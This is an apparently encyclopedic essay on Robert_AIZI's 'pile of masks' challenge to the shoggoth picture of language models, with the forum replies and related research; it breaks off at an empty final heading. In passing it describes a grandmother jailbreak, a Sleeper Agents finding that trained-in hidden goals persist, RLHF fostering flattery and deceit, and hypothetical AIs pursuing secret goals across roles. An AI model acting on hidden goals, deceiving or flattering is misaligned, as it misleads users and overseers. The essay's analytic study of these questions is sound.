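# Robert_AIZI's "Masks All the Way Down" and the Shoggoth Picture of Language Models

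## The shoggoth picture and simulator theory before March 2023

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Since early 2023, people who build or study these models have often drawn them as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiling mask. The mask stands for the polite assistant that users talk to, and the monster for whatever produces the assistant's words. In March 2023, a writer who posts as Robert_AIZI questioned this picture in *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, published on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Robert_AIZI accepted that the friendly assistant is a mask but doubted that any one "real identity" lies beneath it, and suggested that the model might be a pile of masks, none of them the true one.

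Readers of that post already knew roughly how developers train these models, and most also knew a theory, about six months old, of what the training produces.

### How a language model learns to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To train it, developers take a very large body of text and cut it into cases, each made of a context and the token that in fact followed. The sentence "The answer is a question" yields one case with the context "The" and the continuation "answer", another with the context "The answer" and the continuation "is", and so on to the end. In each case the model incurs a loss of

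−log p(actual next token | context),

where p is the probability it had given to the token that really came. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to bring the average loss down. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows such a context. Where the continuation is uncertain, then, a spread of probabilities does better than one confident guess.

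A model with only this training is a base model. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The result continues whatever document the user began. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in the training text.

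Companies that want a product then apply post-training. OpenAI did this in two stages for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of November 2022. It first fine-tuned the model on a smaller set of annotated text to adapt it to dialogue. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The result is the Assistant, the persona that users meet by default.

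### Janus's simulators

In September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT, the pseudonymous researcher Janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. It is mainly about base models, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the recurring example.

Before powerful AI systems existed, writers on AI risk such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom sorted them by what they would be built to do. An agent pursues a goal, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and an oracle gives true answers to questions. Janus held that GPT is none of these, although a suitable prompt can make it behave like any of them.

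The oracle is the easiest to rule out. Training rewards GPT for matching the text, whether or not the text is true, and people write many false things. Janus quotes a user who got the correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a super-smart version of itself. The knowledge was already in the network, but a worse answer was a more likely continuation of the user's first prompt. The genie can be ruled out for a similar reason, because in human writing an instruction isn't always followed by someone obeying it.

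It is harder to rule out calling GPT an agent, because GPT-3 can write goal-directed text. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler who must get radioactive material across several borders, it will plan the bribes, the contacts and the visa. But the same network would just as readily continue a story in which the plan fails, or one told from the border police's point of view. Janus therefore distinguished the agent from the policy, the machine-learning term for the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. Treating the two as the same does little harm in a system trained by reinforcement learning to win at a board game. In GPT, however, the agents are in the text, they come and go with the prompt, and two with opposed aims can share a scene.

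Janus therefore proposed a new category, calling the network a simulator and the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra. Janus modeled the distinction on physics. The laws of physics apply everywhere and have no goals, but some of the things they govern, such as animals, do. If a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, because another student governed by the same laws can pass. Similarly, a wrong answer, a threat or a declaration of love in GPT's output should be attributed primarily to the simulacrum that a particular prompt produced.

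In simulator theory, the text moves forward step by step, and the network supplies the rule for the next step. The theory doesn't require the network to contain a miniature world that includes the author's room and brain. The text also usually doesn't settle who is speaking. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a collection of Janus's writings, a base model generally lacks the information to identify the one process that produced the text it is given. Several runs from one prompt can therefore give different speakers.

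Janus also stated a general version, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor need not produce better agents, since it must also predict incompetent people and things that are not agents, such as the weather. This is why no character in the output can count as the model's identity. Each character depends on a prompt that comes from outside the network, and it can disappear when the scene changes while the network stays the same. The same weights will also produce the opposite of any character. Only the rule for continuing text stays constant across all of them, and that rule is not itself a character.

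### The monster and the mask

Lovecraft's shoggoths appear in *At the Mountains of Madness*, which he wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. They are gelatinous masses that an ancient alien race bred as servants. They can form whatever organs a task requires, and they eventually destroy their makers. It is less clear whether they want anything. Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for his course on post-training, describes servants who gradually developed minds of their own and rebelled. The blogger at Hedonic Escalator, in *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, finds no motive for the revolt in the novella and stresses a line in which the shoggoths have no voice except the imitated accents of their former masters. Commenters on Robert_AIZI's post later argued about this too.

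The comparison with AI is older than ChatGPT. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024), a study of the meme based on 1,271 posts from Twitter (now X), traces it to 2015, when a Reddit user looked at a many-eyed picture made by a Google neural network and wondered whether the machine had created a shoggoth. In the 2022 meme, the shoggoth is the model itself rather than a picture it made.

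The Twitter user TetraspaceWest posted the first such drawing on 30 December 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. Goujon and Ricci give 31 December, which a time zone difference would explain. The drawing is a crude black-and-white Microsoft Paint sketch of two nearly identical tentacled creatures. The left one is labelled "GPT-3" and the right one "GPT-3 + RLHF", and the only other difference is a small smiling mask on the right one. TetraspaceWest was replying to a user who had complained that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had therefore modified it to be understandable. The artist later said the aim was a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible. In mid-January, Janus posted a version in which the masked creature says in a speech bubble that it merely exhibits the behaviours its creators engineered into it.

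On 5 February 2023 another user, anthrupad, drew the version that teachers still use, in which parts of the body represent stages of training. The huge creature is the first stage, prediction on unlabelled text; a pinkish human face growing out of it is supervised fine-tuning; and the little yellow smiley is RLHF, marked "cherry on top". The diagram is reasonable, since the first stage uses by far the most text and the later stages modify the model it produces. Nothing in it implies that the creature has wishes. Later that month Elon Musk tweeted a shoggoth of his own, which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. TetraspaceWest's original had got about 600 in two months.

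### Scott Alexander joins the two

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought simulator theory and the shoggoth drawing together in *Janus' Simulators*, an essay published on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 26 January 2023. He included a coloured version of TetraspaceWest's sketch and named two sections after its halves, "The Maskless Shoggoth On The Left" and "The Masked Shoggoth On The Right".

The maskless half of the picture is GPT-3 as Janus had described it. The masked half is ChatGPT, about which Alexander said he had changed his mind. He had supposed that RLHF turned the simulator into something else, a decent oracle or genie, or an agent whose goal was to help. He now thought that ChatGPT was still a simulator, and that rewards and punishments had narrowed it to one role, the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant, a description he credited to the blogger nostalgebraist. His example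 was the Assistant's habit of telling users that it is a machine learning model. The network says this because it was rewarded for doing so, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if it were rewarded for that instead. The actual statement happens to be true, but on Alexander's account the same process would produce the false one, so the true statement is not the underlying simulator revealing what it is.

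Alexander wrote that GPT, the model under the mask, "just genuinely isn't an agent", and that calling text prediction its goal is like saying that physics has the goal of making things happen in accordance with physical law. One answer he considered to whether such a model is dangerous was that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but a simulator trained to play an agent might be, because the agent it plays, which is the mask, could have bad goals.

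Lambert considers this version of the meme the closest to how he teaches post-training, as selecting one default character from the many that a base model can simulate. He says the drawing leaves open whether post-training conceals an existing stable agent, picks out one persona among many, or builds a default persona in a system that has no single self.

### The shoggoth as an agent

Robert_AIZI argued against the first of these, the belief in a single coherent entity with a motive of its own. The main example was Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and for two decades one of the most prominent people warning about AI. Robert_AIZI quotes him as tweeting that "the actual shoggoth has a motivation Z". Z stands for a motive nobody has identified, but Yudkowsky does assert that there is one. A second quoted tweet, "can I please speak to the shoggoth", is weaker evidence. Robert_AIZI read it as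 a request to speak to the true mind in the model, but a commenter in the thread took a follow-up tweet by Yudkowsky to mean that nobody can talk to the shoggoth at all.

Others shared Yudkowsky's belief. When a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free, a friend of Roose's in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, retell the episode and sum up the popular idea that something "vast, alien and terrifying" lurks behind the friendly chatbot. On Janus's account, Roose had not glimpsed a shoggoth, because a machine that longs for freedom is a familiar character in fiction and a simulator can play it like any other.

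The view of the shoggoth as an agent has persisted. In a statement still circulating in January 2025, Colin Fraser argued that a person chatting with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is co-writing a transcript with the underlying model, which he called the Shoggoth. The person writes the User's lines and the Shoggoth writes Claude's. "But Claude is fake," he said. "The Shoggoth is real." This is Janus's distinction, put more bluntly. Fraser added that the Shoggoth has motivations, "if you can even call them motivations", and that all it wants is to generate text likely to please the people who rate it. The hedge is important because the want he describes is just the RLHF objective restated as a desire. Even if the program is real and the character in its output is fictional, it does not follow that the program wants anything.

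Janus had already rejected an earlier form of this idea. The writer Gwern had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replied that such a roleplayer is an additional hypothesis with its own consequences, since an agent that valued correct prediction should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself, and avoid being switched off. Training doesn't push a base model toward any of this, because the model's output is never fed back to it and no one scores the effects of that output. Each prediction is scored only against the token that actually came next. Janus saw no evidence of the roleplayer, and chose the word "simulator" to mean something that roleplays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

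Simulator theory therefore neither supports nor refutes the agent reading. Janus claimed that GPT is a simulator only insofar as it is "inner-aligned", meaning that the trained network does what its training rewarded, and a low loss alone cannot guarantee that. Post-training weakens the simulator argument further. RLHF samples the model's answers and scores each as a whole, which is the kind of pressure Janus associated with agents. The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* concedes that RLHF upset some of Janus's earlier frameworks, since developers were now rewarding models for acting out one stable, coherent personality.

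## Robert_AIZI's argument for a pile of masks

*Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* is a short post, mostly one analogy and a reply to one objection. Robert_AIZI first grants that the shoggoth picture improves on the naive belief that the AI is just its friendly mask. In the comments he added that he still thought it was a good image because it conveys a lot in few words. He wanted to challenge only the implication that there is a single entity behind the masks, which he thought nobody had really debated.

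### The shell game

In the shell game, a swindler puts a ball under one of three shells, shuffles them and takes bets on where the ball is. The bettor always loses because the swindler has secretly removed the ball. In Robert_AIZI's analogy, the shells are the masks, or simulacra, and the ball is the model's "real identity". The bettor wrongly assumes that one of the shells has the ball, and watching them more closely won't correct that mistake. People make the same mistake when they stop believing in the polite Assistant and decide that the real one is the chatbot that told Kevin Roose it wanted to be free, since that chatbot is also a mask.

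The analogy isn't exact. The street game starts with a ball, whereas Robert_AIZI doesn't suggest that anyone took an identity out of a language model. A bettor could also check for the ball by turning over all three shells, but nobody can check every character a model can play.

One of those characters could be a shoggoth. If a user asks the model to drop the act and speak as the alien underneath, it may well produce a convincing alien. Robert_AIZI asks why anyone would consider that performance more real than the friendly assistant, since both are role-play. His point rules out such confessions as evidence, even though people find them persuasive, and it rules out the Assistant's denials too.

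He instead proposes a pile of masks, some good and some bad, with some easier to reach than others. On this view, post-training makes the Assistant very easy to reach, but the Assistant still doesn't own the other masks.

Robert_AIZI is asking for evidence of an agent, not claiming to prove that none exists. He told a commenter that he wrote the post because he knew of no evidence for a real identity and worried that people were assuming one without foundation. He said he was open to being convinced. Like Janus, who had called the roleplayer an additional hypothesis, he puts the burden of proof on whoever believes in a single entity behind the masks, who should be able to point to something that a pile of masks would not lead us to expect. Neither view is proved, since the same transcripts fit both a single entity and a pile of masks.

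### How a pile of masks could be superhuman

Robert_AIZI anticipated the counterargument that language models must contain an underlying superintelligence because they are superhuman at some tasks. He replied that this doesn't follow, because a single mask might be brilliant, the model might use the best mask for each job, or the masks might in effect pool their answers.

For the pooling he relied on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay that Cleo Nardo had published on LessWrong on 3 March 2023, at most a week earlier. Nardo describes a model's output as a superposition of all the simulacra that could have produced the text so far. The word comes from quantum physics, but here it amounts to an ordinary weighted average:

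P(answer | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(answer | s, text).

The sum runs over the simulacra s. P(s | text) is the weight of s given the text so far, and P(answer | s, text) is the probability that s would give that answer. The weights roughly follow Bayes' rule. Each is proportional to a starting weight, which depends on the training data and the network, multiplied by the probability that the simulacrum would have produced the text. A prompt full of medical vocabulary therefore shifts weight towards doctors and away from poets. Robert_AIZI used the idea only for pooling, but it also helps with the other two cases.

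His example of a brilliant mask is the mathematician John von Neumann. A model that imitated him well would be far outside the normal range of human ability and would still be playing a part. But von Neumann was human, so a faithful imitation would only match the best people. To go further, the model would have to play someone cleverer than anyone who wrote its training text, and asking for such a character can backfire. Nardo imagines a prompt that gives a woman called Jane an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. Descriptions like that come from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. The prompt therefore makes the model more likely to play a Hollywood genius than a real one, and Jane should do worse than a character described only as smart and honest. Nardo gives no measurements for this comparison.

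To use the best mask for each job, the model must change the masks' weights with the question. Suppose half the questions are about medicine and half about verse. A doctor gets 90% of the medical questions right and 30% of the verse ones, and a poet the reverse, so each averages 60%. If the model gives the doctor a weight of 0.9 on medical questions and the poet a weight of 0.9 on verse, it will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time.

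Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They tested it with invented facts, giving each of many simulated experts correct beliefs about a small share of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on paragraphs generated from those beliefs. Even when each expert was right about only 1% of the facts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy, far above any single expert, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

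Pooling is less straightforward. Robert_AIZI imagines a multiple-choice question in a text that a scientist, a doctor or a poet could have written. The scientist would answer A or B, the doctor A or C, and the poet A or D. He concludes that their superposition would answer A. Suppose A is correct, the three masks have equal weights, and each is evenly split between its two answers.

| | A | B | C | D |
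|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Poet | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of the three | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Average, at temperature 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Average, likeliest answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging alone doesn't help here. A model that samples from the average picks A half the time, as each mask would on its own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *Transcendence* that if every source has the same weight on every question, a model that samples from their average can't do better than the best of them.

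The gain comes from how the program picks an answer. Users can set a temperature T, and the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, so A's 1/2 becomes 1/4 and each 1/6 becomes 1/36. After rescaling, A has 3/4. As the temperature approaches zero, A's probability approaches one. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help any of the three masks alone, because each mask's two answers are tied at every temperature. Averaging the masks breaks the tie, so in this example they can pick A more often together than any of them could separately.

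Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote, and they tested the idea on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on the two weaker groups played at a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. They attribute this to less variety in its data, and they found that moves in the same position varied less in that set of games.

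Taking a vote among masks removes errors only when the masks make different ones. If all three masks gave the correct answer A a probability of 0.4 and the wrong answer B a probability of 0.6, sampling would be right 40% of the time, but taking the most likely answer would always be wrong. Masks modelled on people will often share errors like this. Nardo's example is the belief that red angers bulls, which a better model of internet text is more likely to repeat.

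An average of the masks also can't contain an answer that none of them would give. Abreu and colleagues therefore add a way of surpassing the sources that Robert_AIZI doesn't list: combining what different experts know. They asked a small Llama model from Meta questions that each needed one fact from each of two experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Some of the model's ability must then lie in machinery that connects what its sources knew separately, though a shared ability like this is far from a shared motive.

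*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) later found something closer to ordinary collaboration. It reports that models that reason at length before answering do better partly because they simulate a debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. These perspectives can challenge each other's steps, which masks cannot do when they are only averaged together.

This answers the objection, because Robert_AIZI only had to show that superhuman results don't require someone superhuman behind the masks. But it doesn't show that the model is a pile of masks. Zhang and colleagues also proved that low temperature improves on a single source that makes random mistakes, so even a model with only one mask could surpass the person it imitated.

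### What would count as a real self

In the comments, Robert_AIZI considered whether one could find the model's true character by averaging its behaviour over all its masks. He thought the result would depend too much on how the masks were weighted. As an extreme example, he imagined a superintelligent language model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of its prompt has an even number of letters, as "Please" does, and converts the world into paperclips if the number is odd, as in "Could". Making paperclips is the standard example in AI safety of a pointless goal pursued without limit. He asked what the shoggoth would be in this case.

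At most, one could say that the model is trying either to rule kindly or to make paperclips, and Robert_AIZI considered a goal that covers such different behaviour practically meaningless. He noticed that the two characters might still share some aims, such as gaining power. Adding more modes, such as one in which the model immediately deletes itself, could shrink that overlap. The example refutes the claim that every possible language model must have one coherent goal across its characters, but it does not show whether any actual model is built like this.

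It is also hard to reconcile with his view of the stakes. He said the crux for him was whether a powerful language model could coexist with humanity, and he leaned towards yes. He thought people who imagine a weird alien behind the mask will tend to answer no, whereas a pile of masks is safe as long as it is wearing friendly ones. But in his own example, changing one letter of the prompt could replace the friendly mask with a catastrophic one, so writing the prompt would be risky even if the model had no hidden goal.

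To change his mind, Robert_AIZI asked for an account of what it means for the model itself to have a goal separate from its masks, and for evidence that it has one. He gave the example of an AI that secretly wants paperclips, which might play many characters and use every role to nudge the world towards more paperclips. Human actors, he added, may similarly perform in ways that make their real selves famous or well paid, whichever characters they play. A model with such a goal should steer towards the same outcome in unrelated roles. If it did so as a monk, a gangster and a tax adviser, the characters' own motives would not explain it. A shared habit, such as good spelling, would not be enough to show that the model had a goal of its own.

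Of the two illustrations, the paperclip AI is easier to test for, because it has to change how it plays its roles to serve its aim. An ambitious actor often does best by playing each part exactly as written, so the audience sees only the part. A search for a common direction across the masks could therefore find a goal that distorts them, but could miss one that is served by acting faithfully.

Robert_AIZI thought some masks were relatively stable, meaning harder to leave than others. He took his example from Nardo, who calls the character that developers want a "luigi" and its rebellious opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. Nardo conjectured that models tend to fall into the waluigi and stay there, because a rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, but a polite reply could still come from a rude character who is pretending.

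The conjecture is too strong, because polite replies are also evidence for the luigi. Suppose the two characters start with equal weights and the waluigi is polite half the time. Each polite reply then doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, and the chance that rudeness ever appears is at most one half. Robert_AIZI's argument doesn't depend on how strong the pull is, because a mask that is hard to leave is still a mask. He saw no unique stable state that deserved to be called the true intelligence inside the model.

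Another commenter asked whether he meant that the network has a separate part for each role, with no overlap between the parts. He replied, "I don't want to claim any particular model." He claimed only that if the simulacra account is right, it doesn't follow that one simulacrum is privileged. As he understood that account, the model mixes all the processes that could have produced the text, and there are so many that they form something like a continuum. The parts of the network that produce them are "hopelessly superimposed", and the network only approximates the mixture. He would choose this account if he had to choose one, though without complete confidence. So the word "pile" is misleading if it suggests separate objects that someone could lift out one at a time.

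## Replies that something lies behind the masks

Many commenters on *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* agreed that no character a language model plays is its true self. They thought the shoggoth was the process that produces the characters, and that Robert_AIZI was looking for it in the wrong place. They disagreed about whether such a process could want anything.

### The process that scores the tokens

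Ronny Fernandez wrote that the shoggoth is whatever gets a low loss at predicting the next token. It is a different type of thing from the characters, which are patterns in the text it has produced. It doesn't speak English and knows only tokens. He agreed with Robert_AIZI that a shoggoth the model role-plays wouldn't be the real one.

To see the real one, Fernandez said, people should ignore the text on the screen and look at the tokens that go in and the logits that come out. A logit is the network's score for one possible next token, and the models he had in mind had about 50,000 tokens to score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

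p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One of those tokens might begin a doctor's answer and another a poet's, so the scores exist before any one character has spoken.

Another commenter objected that the logits are only part of the model's thinking. The text is also part of it, because each run of the network builds on the text from earlier runs. Someone else pointed out that nothing runs at OpenAI between the end of a reply and the user's next message. So if the shoggoth has a lasting goal, either the weights contain it or the network works it out again from the text each time it runs.

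Fernandez wasn't sure that the process is a mind. But almost any task can be restated as predicting text, so he expected something very good at prediction to be very intelligent, and to have goals somehow related to prediction. When Robert_AIZI described a model that changes from a benevolent ruler to a paperclip maker when one letter of the prompt changes, Fernandez replied with another example. In it, an agent loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Without the agent, the balls would do something else. People find a starting arrangement in which the balls emulate an agent that wants to take over ball world. They change the arrangement slightly, and the balls emulate an agent that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. The two emulated agents have very different aims, but the agent moving the balls has the same goal throughout.

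This shows that a variety of conflicting characters doesn't rule out a single goal underneath. But Fernandez stipulated that someone was moving the balls. The balls would follow the same paths if they obeyed Newton's laws with nobody moving them. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to see the ball-mover do something else for the sake of its goal, such as guard the balls against interference.

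Robert_AIZI liked the example. Citing the LessWrong slogan "Reward is not the optimization target", he replied that training a network to predict better doesn't necessarily make it pursue good prediction for its own sake. When the model runs, it just calculates the logits and has no access to the loss. Like Janus, he saw no reason to expect a language model to make its own text easier to predict. He added that even if prediction were the goal, we could infer little from that about whether the model is safe, because predicting text includes predicting every kind of character.

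Fernandez agreed that the goal wouldn't really be prediction. He said it would be some other goal that this kind of training happens to produce, and could be almost anything. He also said that current models probably weren't mind-like enough to have separate goals and beliefs. His claim is therefore a forecast about stronger models, close to Yudkowsky's claim of an unknown motivation Z. Robert_AIZI's answer rules out only one candidate for Z, but Fernandez had not given the evidence Robert_AIZI asked for.

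### Two meanings of "goal"

A commenter who had followed this exchange suspected that people were using "goal" in two ways. In the behavioural sense, a model has the goal of predicting the next token if its circuits have the effect of predicting it well. In the mechanistic sense, a goal is an internal representation that the model maintains and compares with what it perceives, basing its decisions on the comparison. A river reaches the sea without representing it, so it has at most a behavioural goal. A thermostat minimally meets the mechanistic definition because it compares a set temperature with a measured one.

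The distinction separates Fernandez's claims. If the shoggoth is whatever predicts tokens, with prediction as its behavioural goal, he has only renamed something Robert_AIZI already accepted. If training has put some other goal inside the network, and that goal guides its outputs, he contradicts the pile-of-masks picture. A commenter compared the shoggoth to the selfish gene, since it survives when chatbots built on it do well. Genes spread without representing their own survival, so the shoggoth's survival is a behavioural goal too.

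Robert_AIZI adopted the distinction and now said that the model as a whole has no behavioural goal more precise than predicting the next token, whereas its characters do. ChatGPT with its hidden prompt has the behavioural goal of being a helpful assistant, and a model playing a paperclip maximiser has the goal of making paperclips. This is a claim about how best to describe behaviour, so it can't exclude a hidden mechanistic goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that this matters for safety because a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals.

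*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither kind of goal is easy to measure. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its path fits all three. Looking inside the mouse may not settle the question, because the mouse could find cheese by searching for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but this is too strong, since networks with very different weights can do the same job. Researchers might still find a goal in a network's activity while it runs.

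Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something of this kind. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, 253 tasks with two to four steps each, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, whose output encoded the next step. Three tokens before the code for a step began, they could decode a correct description of the step from this output about 90% of the time. When they copied the output into the model while it worked on a program in another language, the model carried out the same step with different code in up to 96% of cases, counting partial successes.

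The model repeatedly compared the task in the prompt with the code written so far, rather than carrying this goal forward from token to token. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed the information that a wider set of 250 heads took from the task description, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time. Changing the heads' record of progress worked 57% of the time, compared with 3% for the same change to random heads.

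This is close to the commenter's mechanistic goal, and it goes beyond Robert_AIZI's description of the characters, since the model can represent the goals it pursues in a role. But the goal came from the prompt, so the coding tasks couldn't have revealed a goal that belonged to the model across all its roles. An informal test came slightly closer to revealing one. The researchers took a model that others had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice and told it that the user had had enough of her husband. Just before the reply, the heads' output suggested drastic action, whereas the original model's suggested milder advice. The prompt was the same, so the difference came from the weights. But these were only a few examples, and the descriptions didn't always match the replies.

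### Whether the process must be as clever as its characters

Another commenter gave the process a much more active part than Fernandez had, arguing that it works out what situation a text describes, decides which parts to model in detail, and prunes and reshapes distributions of possible characters. It must therefore be at least as capable as the cleverest character it can model. The commenter said current models weren't generally intelligent, so for now the shoggoth would do nothing odd. But if a model reached human-level general intelligence, the shoggoth would too, its rules of thumb would turn into goals and values, and it could then use any character as a puppet.

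Robert_AIZI asked for evidence and offered physics, Janus's own analogy, as a counterexample. Physics gives rise to intelligent people, but he doubted that it is itself intelligent or has goals.

The commenter answered that physics doesn't have to predict anything efficiently. It computes every detail without representing the people who emerge from the particles. A language model has limited computing power, so it has to take shortcuts. Researchers had already found abstract concepts inside models, which seemed to reason about things like narrative tropes rather than the precise details of a scene. If a model handles characters in this efficient way, the commenter saw no reason for it to handle distributions of characters differently, but admitted that none of this was decisive.

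The reply weakens the analogy with physics, but it supports only half of the original argument. Efficiency is a reason to expect many characters to share clever machinery, but it gives no reason to expect that machinery to acquire values. A different commenter argued from efficiency that training should tend not to produce an alien mind with its own goals, because such a mind would take up weights that could otherwise reduce prediction error.

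People who believed in the shoggoth disagreed about its intelligence. One commenter sided with Yudkowsky but called it the shoggoth of the Chinese room, after John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. The commenter considered this shoggoth stupid, with its power coming from speed and a huge store of data, and compared its characters to the face of Jesus on a piece of toast.

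### Who does the acting

RogerDearnaley said he had always assumed the shoggoth was masks all the way down, since that would explain all its eyes. He suggested a skilled Method actor doing improvisation as a less scary image. Gwern replied that masks don't think or compute anything, so if there is nothing but masks, it is unclear where the acting happens. Gwern thought it made more sense to say there is an actor under the mask. Lambert counts the exchange as part of the lore that students of post-training should know.

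In Gwern's account, a text usually has a single speaker or writer, whom the model must infer from the words and then imitate. The writer might be wearing one mask over another, but the deeper masks leave so little trace in the text that a model can hardly learn about them. Gwern thought jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, fit this account. In one, the user asks the model to play a grandmother who tells bedtime stories about making napalm. Very little text features an OpenAI assistant pretending to be a grandmother, so the grandmother tends to replace the assistant instead of becoming a second mask over it. The replacement is often incomplete because RLHF has trained the model so strongly to be the assistant.

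That is a good argument against a stack in which each mask hides another, as "all the way down" suggests. But Robert_AIZI's masks are alternatives, so he would expect one to replace another. Gwern is right that something has to do the computing, but Robert_AIZI never denied it. An actor also has a life and ambitions offstage. Robert_AIZI's original question was whether the network has anything similar, and calling it an actor doesn't answer that.

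Dearnaley answered that these masks are animated, and that each simulated character can think and plan for whatever it wants. In his account, the model as a whole is unified only by always trying to infer which role to play. He developed the idea in January 2024 in *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, a LessWrong post that replaces the monster with a stage, a cast of animatronic dolls and a puppeteer.

The stage is the base model, which has no goals, much as in Janus's account. The dolls are the characters, which have goals, know different things and can be in conflict. The stage builds them all from the same parts, so they share its limitations. If a model has trouble seeing that "A is B" can also mean "B is A", every character it plays will have the same trouble. All the masks can therefore share a flaw that doesn't reflect anyone's goals.

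Post-training adds the puppeteer. Dearnaley imagines a company hiring Stephen King to write all the example replies for its assistant. Different prompts would still bring out different assistants, but nearly all of them would be Stephen King characters. In practice the author is an organisation, whose policies and habits leave a similar imprint. Reinforcement learning makes the puppeteer more worrying. The stage has learned flattery and deceit from human writing, and training makes them more likely whenever they improve an assistant's score.

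A puppeteer with motives would challenge the pile-of-masks picture, because it would influence many characters at once. But Dearnaley says that a thorough enough prompt can produce scenes without the puppeteer, so it stands behind the assistants rather than every mask. It would also explain one commenter's observation in the thread that ChatGPT and Bing, when put under stress, kept returning to the same friendly and "surprisingly agentic" behaviour, often related to rights. Someone replied that this was just the RLHF mask.

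Dearnaley argued that a puppeteer with a secret goal would gradually lose it during reinforcement learning. If it always played its honest role perfectly, the circuits storing the secret would do no useful work, and the usual penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs would help erase them. A footnote in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* reports that the paper *Sleeper Agents* later tested this and found no perceptible decay at the one setting it tried. A hidden goal may therefore persist once it has been trained in.

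### A machine that makes characters

One commenter objected to the word "pile" by describing what a network learns as it trains. It starts with random weights, then learns how common each token is, then stock phrases, and then small algorithms, such as one for working out which of two people a sentence should name next. Eventually it models whatever produced the text, usually a writer who has some model of the characters. Different parts of the network may hold different stereotypes, but a general procedure combines them into a mask when a prompt calls for a character. On this view, the model is "a machine which can produce them on demand" rather than a store of finished masks.

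This contradicts the image more than the argument, because Robert_AIZI had already declined to say that each role has its own part of the network. Another commenter similarly said that many simulated identities use the same basic strategies for generating text, and suggested thinking of the true model as the combination of those strategies. Robert_AIZI offered a compromise, a hydra whose body does a fair amount of the thinking while its heads control access to the body. In this picture, nobody can talk to the body, just as nobody can talk to a person's lizard brain. At best, a head can role-play as the body. The commenter thought this could work.

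The hydra picture implies that the characters share machinery that can think, but not that the machinery has aims. Later research suggests that some characters are fairly distinct. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), certain personas, including the Assistant and an "evil" one, can be identified in principled ways and have dedicated mechanisms that support them. The paper proposes that such personas are stable regions in a space of possible characters, which the model tends to settle into. That doesn't decide between a store and a machine, since a machine can also have settings it easily falls into.

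### What Lovecraft's creature wanted

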